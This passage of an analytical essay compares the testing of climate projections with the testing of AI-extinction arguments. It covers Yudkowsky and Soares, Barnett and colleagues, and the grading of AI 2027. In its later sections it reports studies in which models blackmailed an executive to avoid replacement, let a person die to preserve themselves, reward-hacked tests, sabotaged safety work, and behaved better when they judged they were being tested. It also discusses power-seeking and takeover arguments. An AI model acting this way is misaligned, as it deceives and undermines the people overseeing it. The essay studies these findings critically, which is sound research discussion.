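| Aggressive cuts | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The rule selects the middle course without requiring anyone to assign a probability to either model, but someone still has to decide which models are credible. Suppose scientists add an even hotter model in which the three policies cost 20, 13 and 8. The largest regrets become 12, 5 and 3, and the rule now selects aggressive cuts. The decision then depends on whether the third model is credible, and agreement between the other two cannot settle that.

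## Confidence from known physical mechanisms

If all the large climate models shared a mistake, comparing them with one another might never reveal it. Scientists would still have strong reasons to expect warming, because they can estimate it without those models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confidence that global temperature will keep rising usually rests on this understanding of the greenhouse effect, with which the large models agree.

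### A calculation by hand

Carbon dioxide absorbs heat on its way from the ground to space. At the wavelengths it absorbs, heat escapes only from high in the atmosphere, where little of the gas lies above. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet takes in more energy than it loses until it has warmed. A standard approximation for the forcing, in watts per square metre, is:

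forcing ≈ 5.35 × ln(*C* / *C*₀)

*C*₀ is the old concentration of carbon dioxide, *C* is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, the forcing is 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7. Because the formula is logarithmic, every doubling adds about the same amount. The rise so far, from about 280 to about 425 parts per million, gives a forcing of 2.2.

Most of this figure comes from laboratory physics. Physicists measure how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs each wavelength, then add up the effect through the whole atmosphere. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) gives 2.9 watts for the immediate effect of a doubling, with an error of less than 1% from the laboratory data. The stratosphere, the layer of air from roughly 10 to 50 km up, then cools within months and sends less heat to space, which adds 0.9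 watts. Clouds and land also adjust before the surface has warmed much, and scientists can estimate these adjustments worldwide only with large models. The IPCC's 2021 value, which includes them, is about 3.9 watts.

The planet must then warm until it loses an extra 3.9 watts per square metre. The Earth sends about 240 watts per square metre to space as heat, as much as a perfectly black object would at 255 kelvin (−18 °C). Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so one degree of warming adds about 4 × 240/255, or 3.8 watts per square metre. A more careful calculation, which includes the real temperatures, water vapour and clouds at each height, gives about 3.2. Dividing 3.9 by 3.2 gives 1.2 °C of warming if nothing else changes.

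Other things do change, and most of them reduce the extra heat the planet loses. Sherwood and colleagues' central estimates are:

| Response to 1 °C of warming | Change in heat lost to space, watts per square metre | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer planet radiates more | +3.20 | Radiation physics and measured temperatures |
| Warmer air holds more water vapour, partly offset by extra warming aloft | −1.15 | Thermodynamics, observations and models |
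| Snow and ice shrink, so the surface absorbs more sunlight | −0.30 | Observations and models |
| Clouds change | −0.45 | Satellites, detailed cloud simulations and theory |
| Total | +1.30 | |

Dividing 3.9 by 1.3 gives a climate sensitivity of 3 °C. The total is uncertain by 0.44 either way, so the sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 2.2 °C (3.9/1.74) to 4.5 °C (3.9/0.86). The range extends further above 3 °C than below it because the same change in the divisor changes the result more when the divisor is smaller.

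Clouds account for most of that uncertainty. Satellites show how clouds respond when one year is warmer than another, but clouds may respond differently to a century of warming. Some simulations use grid cells about 10 metres wide and directly calculate the air motions that form low clouds, instead of using a cloud formula. But they cover only a small area and rely on a larger-scale model for the surrounding conditions. If changes in clouds neither amplified nor reduced warming overall, the sensitivity would still be about 2.2 °C.

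By the same calculation, the much lower sensitivity that traditional sceptics propose, 0.5 to 1 °C, would require the planet to lose at least 3.9 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming. That is more than the 3.2 it would lose without feedbacks, so the feedbacks would have to oppose warming overall. But water vapour, the best understood of the large feedbacks, amplifies warming.

### Fingerprints that separate causes

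The hand calculation predicts that more carbon dioxide will warm the surface. A brighter sun would also do that, but the two causes have different effects in the stratosphere. Ozone there heats the air by absorbing sunlight, and carbon dioxide cools it by radiating heat to space. More carbon dioxide therefore cools the stratosphere while warming the air below, whereas more sunlight would warm both.

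| Cause | Lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide | Warms | Cools, most strongly high up |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms |
| Large volcanic eruption | Cools for a few years | Warms briefly |
| Loss of ozone | Changes little | Cools |

Scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated carbon dioxide's fingerprint in 1967 with a model that represented the atmosphere as a single column of air. They doubled the concentration from 150 to 300 parts per million, then again to 600. Each time, the lower atmosphere warmed and the stratosphere cooled, and the cooling increased with height. They could not have tuned this result to satellite measurements of the stratosphere, because no long satellite record existed.

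For decades, scientists could test the prediction properly only up to about 25 km, the limit of most balloon and satellite records they used. UCLA's *Stratospheric cooling* explains that damage to the ozone layer, and its later recovery, made the effect of carbon dioxide hard to isolate below that height. The air between 25 and 50 km offers a clearer test because ozone changes affect it less. Satellite measurements in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) show that this layer cooled by 1 to 2 °C between 1986 and 2022.

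To find out whether chance could explain the whole pattern, they:

1. averaged 32 runs of nine climate models to get the expected temperature changes at each latitude and height
2. measured how quickly the satellite readings came to resemble that pattern
3. measured how quickly the same resemblance grew by chance in 4,050 simulated years with constant forcing
4. divided the observed trend by the typical size of the chance trends

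A ratio above 3 is unlikely to arise by chance. For the lower atmosphere alone, the ratio was between 4.6 and 6.6, depending on the satellite dataset. Including the lower stratosphere raised it to between 6.7 and 9.0, and including the air up to 50 km raised it to about 38.

The estimate of what could happen by chance comes from models, so the problem of circularity returns. But Santer and colleagues calculate that the result would fail only if the models underestimated natural fluctuations in the stratosphere by more than a factor of ten, and they found no sign of an error that large. Another weakness is that only one research group produces suitable maps of temperature in the upper layer, so the datasets that cover it are not independent.

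The models also simulated significantly more stratospheric cooling than the satellites recorded. Santer and colleagues think errors in the forcings are a plausible reason, though the satellite data may also contain errors. The mismatch counts against the models' accuracy but doesn't suggest that the sun was responsible, because a brighter sun would have warmed the upper stratosphere. Stratospheric warming as carbon dioxide increased would have been a serious failure for the theory, and is one of the results RealClimate's reader listed in 2008.

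The fingerprint is much weaker evidence of how strongly the surface will warm. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere directly, whether or not clouds at lower levels amplify the warming, so models with sensitivities of 2 and 5 °C could both reproduce the fingerprint.

### Ruling out other explanations

Some critics have proposed that cosmic rays caused the recent warming. The sun's activity affects how many of these particles reach the Earth, and they might help clouds form. Large climate models usually leave this process out, so comparing models with and without greenhouse gases can't rule out cosmic rays as the cause. Parker notes that laboratory experiments and observations appear to have ruled them out. The IPCC concluded in 2021, with high confidence, that cosmic rays had contributed a negligible amount of warming since 1750.

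In a 2018 study that Parker describes, Chris Folland and colleagues used a statistical equation instead of a large climate model. They fitted it to monthly global temperatures from 1891 to 2015, using estimates of greenhouse gases, airborne particles, volcanoes, sunlight and natural fluctuations such as El Niño. They then left out each of three periods of slow warming in turn, fitted the equation to the remaining years, and generally succeeded in predicting the missing temperatures. This makes it less likely that the equation matched the slow periods only because it had been fitted to them. An unknown cause could still have contributed a little, but to account for most of the warming, it would have had to vary in much the same way as the known causes.

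Physical explanations can also make a theory too easy to defend. Parker warns that scientists can choose among many possible causes, each of uncertain size, so they might have been able to explain the opposite result too. They may also settle on the first mechanism that fits. Her example is the slowdown in warming after 1998. Other scientists criticised Kosaka and Xie for concluding too quickly that the Pacific had caused it. Manabe and Wetherald's prediction is stronger evidence than such an explanation because they stated the direction of change at each height before satellites measured it.

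### Combining three lines of evidence

Sherwood and 24 co-authors used three kinds of evidence to try to narrow the range for climate sensitivity: the physical processes behind the hand calculation, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. They estimated the warming implied by the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. They judged this to be close to climate sensitivity as usually defined, though possibly somewhat lower.

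Scientists can estimate climate sensitivity from the historical record by using the planet's energy budget. In an invented example, forcing has risen by 2 watts per square metre, the Earth has warmed by 1 °C, and it is still gaining 0.6 watts. The 1 °C of warming must therefore have increased the heat it loses to space by the other 1.4 watts. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts of forcing, so the sensitivity is 3.9/1.4, or 2.8 °C. But nobody knows exactly how much airborne particles have offset greenhouse warming, so the total forcing is uncertain. If it was only 1.5 watts, the sensitivity is 4.3 °C, and if it was 2.5, the sensitivity is 2.1 °C.

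Past climates provide the best evidence against very high values of climate sensitivity. A sensitivity of 6 °C would require the last ice age to have been about 7 °C colder than the nineteenth century, which is at the extreme end of the estimates, and the ice sheets to have had less than half the cooling effect that most studies give them. Past climates are also evidence against very low values. A sensitivity of 1 °C would require the ice age to have been only 3 °C colder, and the ice sheets to have had two to four times the cooling effect usually reconstructed.

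Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence with Bayes' theorem. Roughly, they multiplied together how well each sensitivity accounted for each line of evidence:

support for a sensitivity ∝ process evidence × historical evidence × past-climate evidence

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Lines of evidence can give different ranges without conflicting. If one line shows that climate sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is below 4 °C, together they place it between 3 and 4 °C.

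The median estimate was 3.1 °C, with a 66% chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. The likely range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when the researchers changed their starting assumptions and allowed for extra uncertainty. They found values below 2 °C hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. They acknowledge that the calculation depends on expert judgment, for instance about how wrong each line could be, so the probabilities are less firm than they look.

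### What independence requires

As with agreement among models, multiplying is justified only if the lines of evidence would not all be wrong for the same reason. Large climate models are an obvious source of shared error, because scientists use them to interpret all three lines. For example, they use models to estimate how clouds respond to warming and how the recent pattern of sea temperatures affected the historical record. Sherwood and colleagues reply that each line relies on different features of the models, and that they did not use the models' own sensitivities as evidence. Jeffrey Kiehl's work had also raised the possibility that modellers discarded models that didn't fit past warming. To guard against this, Sherwood and colleagues supported their cloud estimates with satellite observations and detailed cloud simulations, and avoided estimates of particle forcing that relied on the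 temperature record.

They did find one error that could affect two lines of evidence in the same direction. The eastern tropical Pacific has warmed less than most models expect. If carbon dioxide itself keeps the east relatively cool, both the process evidence and the historical evidence, as scientists currently interpret them, would imply too high a sensitivity. To test how much this mattered, the researchers treated half of the uncertainty about the warming pattern's effect as common to both lines. The 90% range from those two lines alone widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because most of the uncertainty in each line had other sources.

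That test covers only errors that someone has thought of. But Sherwood and colleagues argue that a strong unknown cloud feedback should have left signs in the historical record or past climates. Scientists would have missed it in both only if a second, unrelated unknown effect happened to cancel it. The argument is persuasive for feedbacks that have already operated, but weaker for one that begins only in a climate warmer than those they examined.

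### Small errors in a model's equations

In *Climate Change*, the philosopher Frigg summarises another objection, which he developed with the statistician Leonard Smith and others. Chaos makes exact forecasts impossible, but scientists with a perfect model could still give accurate probabilities by running it from many slightly different starting states. This method fails if the model's equations are slightly wrong, a problem Frigg calls structural model error. He argues that in a nonlinear model, even a very small error of this kind can seriously compromise the probabilities people need for decisions.

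For example, suppose a scientist is predicting the size of an insect population, *x*, measured as a fraction of the largest possible population. The scientist's model calculates next year's value as 4*x*(1 − *x*), but the true multiplier is 3.98, half a percent lower than the model's 4. The scientist knows that *x* is now between 0.3000 and 0.3001.

| | Lowest value after six years | Highest value after six years |
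|---|---|---|
| Scientist's model | 0.314 | 0.321 |
| Real population | 0.631 | 0.636 |

The model's runs agree closely, so the scientist would confidently forecast a population half its real size. More runs would not help, because they would all use the wrong multiplier. The scientist could find the error only by comparing the forecast with the real population.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that Frigg and Smith's case against climate models is an argument by analogy, and that the analogy has limits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the argument overstates the limitations of climate projections. In 2019 Winsberg and two others questioned whether mathematics shows that small structural errors usually do this much damage. An example like the one with insects shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in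 climate models.

The effect of a structural error also depends on what scientists are trying to predict. In the insect example, the wrong multiplier makes the forecast wrong for a particular year, but both versions of the rule produce populations that fluctuate over almost the same range, so the error matters much less to someone who wants only that range. Projecting average global temperature is more like predicting the range, and conservation of energy limits the answer. Structural errors, such as those in how a model represents clouds, can still distort the projection, but scientists can check it against the hand calculation and past climates.

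### Global warming and London's rain

A set of British projections called UKCP09 was far more detailed, giving probabilities for squares 25 km across, based on one global model from the UK's Met Office. On a medium emissions path, it gave a 50% chance that average summer rainfall in central London would be 20–30% lower in 2080. Frigg and his co-authors argued that known errors in the models made such precise local probabilities untrustworthy. Winsberg and Goodwin thought this criticism went too far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether the same objections apply to the new set of projections that followed in 2019.

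We can't project London's rainfall with a calculation like 3.9 divided by 1.3. The whole planet gains or loses energy only by exchanging radiation with space, but winds constantly carry heat and moisture into and out of a city. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, which is a good reason to expect heavier downpours in many places. But we can't work out from basic physics where summer storms will go. If they moved a few hundred kilometres north, London could become drier and Scotland wetter with almost no change in the global average.

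Errors in regional winds therefore matter much more to the London projection than to a projection of global temperature. Natural variability is also larger in a single city, so it takes longer to tell whether a change in rainfall is part of a trend. Climate projections are generally more trustworthy for large areas and averages over long periods, and where scientists understand the processes well.

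Frigg does not see the uncertainty as a reason to delay action on climate change. He and two colleagues have argued that expert judgment should be central to local projections, and he wants policymakers to plan for severe uncertainty instead of demanding detailed forecasts.

A 50% probability for one city is also hard to refute, because either outcome in 2080 would be compatible with it. Checking such probabilities takes many forecasts from widely separated places and different periods, since one shift in the winds could make the forecasts for hundreds of neighbouring squares wrong at once.

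## The charge against AI-risk claims and the appeal to mechanism

The greenhouse calculation gives scientists a reason to expect warming without waiting for 2100. Some people who fear that AI will kill everyone also reason from a mechanism, in their case the way developers train AI systems. One example is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. They argue that if developers use anything like present methods to train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, it will have aims very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

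Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered that nobody can test this theory. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Barnett and his coauthors argue that a theory about training should have consequences for systems that people have already trained. If it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand evidence from an existing superintelligence, which they say would be unreasonable.

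The word "functionally" matters because the book's title, like a climate projection, is a conditional claim that could in principle be refuted. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. But if it is true, nobody will be left to record the result. Scientists who project the climate of 2100 can check their models against the warming of 2040, and the critics want a similar early check for AI.

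### Six cases and two readings

Developers train an AI system by gradient descent rather than writing its aims into it. This procedure repeatedly makes small changes to billions of numbers inside the system so that its output scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people ended up liking ice cream, which would have been hard to predict.

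The book's online supplement lists six cases in which AI systems seem to have gone in directions nobody wanted:

- Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, resorted to blackmail and scheming in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".
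- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases fit their theory of "alien drives" and contradict the view that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues think a theory of "human drives" fits them better, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

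They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They consider gradient descent closer to learning in a brain, as when a child grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest and very probably comes to condemn it too.

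The human reading is also weak, because people have done almost every bad thing imaginable, so "human drives" could explain nearly any misconduct after the fact. A better test would look for behaviour that the two theories predict differently. In *All of 1a3orn's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn put a version of Pielke's question to people who call language models deeply alien, asking what the world would look like if the models weren't. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested several comparisons whose results could count for or against his view, such as whether a model is good and bad at the same tasks as people, and whether it needs similar amounts of data to learn the same things.

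They would show how differently a model thinks, but a system can think much as people do and still be dangerous. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told 1a3orn that current systems seem to fall within the range of human behaviour, and found this discouraging. He thinks our survival depends on making them far more honest than typical people. A reader of the Mechanize essay similarly said that a single human who became superintelligent might well cause disaster by pursuing selfish aims.

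### Whether friendly behaviour counts against the theory

Millions of people use AI systems every day, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors treat this as direct evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who reply that it is weak evidence because developers trained the systems to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors object that anyone could explain away any good behaviour in this way. They give the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

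Bayes' theorem partly supports each side, because a friendly conversation can be evidence against unintended aims, but only weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training gives AI systems unintended aims. She expects a friendly conversation 95% of the time if it does, since training rewards friendliness, and 99% of the time if it doesn't. A friendly conversation then lowers her estimate only from 50% to 49%.

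A test that gives the system a reason to misbehave is more informative. Suppose she expects it to reveal bad conduct 80% of the time if the theory is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Bad conduct then raises her confidence in the theory from 50% to 73%, and good conduct lowers it to 22%. Anyone who counts the six cases in favour of the theory therefore has to accept that good conduct in the same tests would have counted against it.

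Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, says that MIRI's core predictions about AI at its present level are coming true. He mentions deception, hacking and drives that nobody intended. This is the right sort of answer to the charge, but it would be stronger with dates and amounts. MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, suggested that an AI without a body could earn money and be charismatic. Such claims have held up well, but a dull chatbot wouldn't have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic.

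Barnett and his co-authors accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of saying, whenever new evidence appears, that their theory was compatible with it all along. Their main example is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make them friendly. People at MIRI have replied that they always expected a superintelligence to understand human wishes, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett had accepted this before he wrote the essay, but he remembered them also saying that specifying what people value would be hard. As with the cold Antarctic, the dispute is partly about what the theory originally said.

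Bets would fix the wording of predictions in advance. One critic complained that attempts to agree a bet on AI risk with Soares had failed, and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano had barely persuaded Yudkowsky to bet on when AI would solve a mathematics olympiad challenge. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, objected that this account did not seem honest. The bet with Yudkowsky was about the speed of AI progress, so it would not have tested whether AI is dangerous.

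### The climate of 2100 and the weather in two months

The dispute about endpoints began before the book. When MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy for shutting down development of the most advanced AI, Barnett commented that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new that should happen before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky's answer to this complaint was that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett said this answer "seems like a cop-out". Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 reasonably well, although nobody can predict the weather two months ahead.

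That is true of climate and weather. Mass (2022) points out in *How can we predict the climate 50 years from now* that they are different kinds of problem, because only a weather forecast depends mainly on the atmosphere's starting state.

Barnett replied that weather is a single value and climate is an average. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that a later state is easier to predict than an earlier one. The proper comparison would be between the climate of 2040 and the climate of 2100, and scientists don't generally find 2100 easier to predict.

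The best answer in the exchange came from a commenter who granted that a true theory of the endpoint needn't predict everything that happens before it, but argued that it will usually predict something. People who project the climate of 2100 nearly always have projections for 2040 and 2070, and it would be suspicious if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even if she can't predict its colour.

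Yudkowsky's defenders offered cases where the end is easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within the hour. A person who can't predict a chess program's moves can still be sure that it will win.

The atom is a good model for any event that can happen only once, including extinction. If the chance is *h* each year, the chance that it has happened after *n* years is:

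1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 3%, the probability is 26% after ten years and 90% after 75, so the later outcome is more certain. But physicists know the atom's half-life because they have watched many other atoms decay, and chess players know from thousands of games that the program wins. Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligences from which to estimate *h*.

Barnett also asked what the chess game stands for. The analogy assumes most of what Yudkowsky needs to prove, namely that people and AIs are two opposing sides, that the AI wants to win and that only one side can.

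Kokotajlo, who took part in the exchange, objected to the word "unfalsifiable." He argued that if two theories make the same predictions until it is too late, both are equally untestable until then, so the critics can't count this in favor of their own theory. He also complained that MIRI had long said powerful AI was coming and would kill everyone, that most people denied both claims, and that many now accept the first but call the second unfalsifiable. His complaint has some force, but predicting that a technology will arrive is different from predicting what it will do.

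### What would take the place of energy conservation

Skeptical Science's *Chaos theory and global warming* attributes the predictability of climate to the Earth's energy imbalance. A measured forcing pushes global temperature in a known direction, and conservation of energy limits how far an average can drift. For AI, the counterparts are much weaker:

| | Global temperature | The conduct of a superintelligence |
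|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | Forcing, in watts per square metre | Computing power and research, which affect what systems can do |
| What limits the outcome | Conservation of energy | No agreed law |
| What averages out | Decades of weather | Perhaps nothing, if one event is decisive |
| What people can check earlier | Warming by 2040 | The conduct of weaker systems, whose relevance is in dispute |

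Trends in AI capability are the closest analogue to a climate forcing, but they don't show what a capable system will try to do. People who expect disaster have proposed two general principles for predicting that.

One proposed mechanism is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so very different systems should all try to gain power and avoid being switched off. Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, long before anyone could test it on a language model. It implies a prediction about weaker systems, which counts in its favour. But it applies only to systems that pursue long-term aims, and it doesn't predict how strongly they would seek power or resist being switched off.

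The other principle is a counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that many different aims could lead an AI to act nicely during training, and that most of them would be fatal to us if it pursued them without restraint. This makes a fatal aim likely only if training picks among those aims more or less at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would be useless. Most of the ways to fit a network's training data would fail on new data, yet trained networks usually do well on it. Training favours some solutions over others, and counting the solutions doesn't show which ones it favours.

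Popper objected more generally to long-range forecasts of this kind, arguing that human history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this argument against people who plan for the distant future. It also reports the reply that climatologists make long-run predictions by saying what will happen under certain conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares also state a condition, which is that developers keep using similar training methods. However, climate modellers can use tested physics to calculate what follows from their condition, while nobody has an equation for deriving an AI's aims from its training data.

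### Three experiments on unintended behaviour

Without such an equation, researchers have to find out by experiment what training does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave people. The original model never did. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

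A control experiment suggests why. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the model learned to write the same flaws but didn't turn hostile, so the apparent purpose of the code made the difference. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside the model that was linked to villainous characters, and adjusting it could increase or reduce the hostility. This supports the human reading, since the villains came from human writing. The researchers also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely undid the damage.

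Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he wouldn't have predicted Betley's result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If learning one bad habit makes a model bad in general, good qualities may be linked in the same way. So he treated an observation as evidence against his pessimism, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing could count against it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other kinds of tests. When asked to work on software for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Standard safety training improved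 its behavior in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked independently. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better, reducing the other misconduct by 75 to 90%, although the model cheated as much as before.

The blackmail case comes from a third study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic. They tested 16 models from several companies in an invented office where each model could read and send email. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

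### How much artificial settings matter

Lynch and colleagues had placed the incriminating emails where the model would find them and left it few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail. They knew of no such case outside a test. The 96% is therefore the rate in one contrived situation and is almost no evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares research on scheming AIs with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which scientists relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into animals' behaviour. It calls for proper controls and clearer theories. Betley's study has good controls. The blackmail study is more open to the criticism, because a model trained on many thrillers may simply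 be continuing the story.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Artificial settings can therefore understate bad behaviour as well as exaggerate it.

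One reader of the Mechanize essay protested that critics demand experiments and then dismiss them as toys, even though the experimenters wanted only to show that the behaviour was possible. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it doesn't justify citing them as evidence that the behaviour is likely.

Even misconduct that nobody disputes may not decide between the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce an interest in things that merely go along with success, such as a score, so cheating on programming tasks fits their account. Barnett and his co-authors also list reward hacking, the pursuit of scores by unintended means, among the most plausible future risks.

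### From unintended aims to extinction

The conclusion of the book depends on at least four claims:

1. Training can give an AI aims that its developers didn't intend.
2. The AI will sometimes act on those aims against people's wishes.
3. Developers won't find and correct them before a system is too powerful to correct.
4. That system will be able to kill everyone, and its aims will lead it to do so.

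The experiments are good evidence for the first claim, at least if an "aim" means a lasting tendency in behaviour. They also give some support to the second, though in artificial settings. They provide almost no evidence about the fourth, which concerns a system nobody has built.

People can therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Suppose the evidence raises someone's confidence in the first two claims together from 70% to 95%. If she gives the other two together a 90% chance, her probability of extinction rises from 63% to 86%. If she gives them 2%, it rises from 1.4% to 1.9%. These numbers are invented, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can justify real ones. But people's actual estimates also differ widely. In 2024 Barnett put the risk of extinction this century below 20%, and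 said that several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% without a global pause. According to another participant in that exchange, Soares believes that several separate routes lead to disaster, so a single chain of claims would understate his case. Each route would still need its own support for the later steps.

The third claim is the one where more evidence could help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect so sharp a break. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they say AIs will pass through a similar stage. They add that from GPT-1 to GPT-5, developers made language models far more obedient by finding faults and fixing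 them.

Users could see those faults, and the systems had little to gain by hiding them. Kokotajlo told 1a3orn that nobody has yet tested an AI in a situation similar enough to the one that matters, in which the AI knows it could take control. Climate scientists met a milder form of this problem with CESM2, which simulated the recent climate well but failed badly on the last ice age. They could test the model on such a different climate because the ice age had left traces. AI developers have no such record, but they could note each fault they correct and measure how often it returns when the next system has more freedom to act. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect corrections to fail more often as systems gain power, while Barnett and his co-authors should expect them to keep working. Both sides could publish their expected rates before the next system is ready.

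## AI forecasts checked against outcomes, past data and one another

Some forecasters of AI progress have published dated predictions that other people can check. The most detailed are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors released in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading AI company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone. The tests that scientists apply to climate projections also work on forecasts like these, but so far they have revealed much more about how fast AI is improving than about whether it will be dangerous.

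### What AI 2027 got right and wrong about 2025

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions ten months later in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65%, and the project judged most of its descriptions of events to be on schedule.

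| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start on its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the overall figure. A plain average of the 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast since the grading.

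At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32. AI would then take over programming at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The authors expect computing power to grow more slowly, which delays the dates further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Some of the misses were partly errors of measurement. One of the lowest scores, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario appeared, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a trial in which programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. AI Futures Project told a reader that the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025 because of the trial, and that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

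The programming test was also faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, which models had often failed. At least 59% of these, or about 82 problems, had checks that rejected correct answers, so a system that solved all 500 correctly might have scored only about 84%, just below the forecast. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their scores. Correcting for both errors would take a new set of problems.

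METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the forecast's underlying model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph. Most readers had seen only the graph, so it is the fairer standard for judging the public forecast. But the graph was drawn incorrectly and misrepresented the model, so its failure is not evidence against the model.

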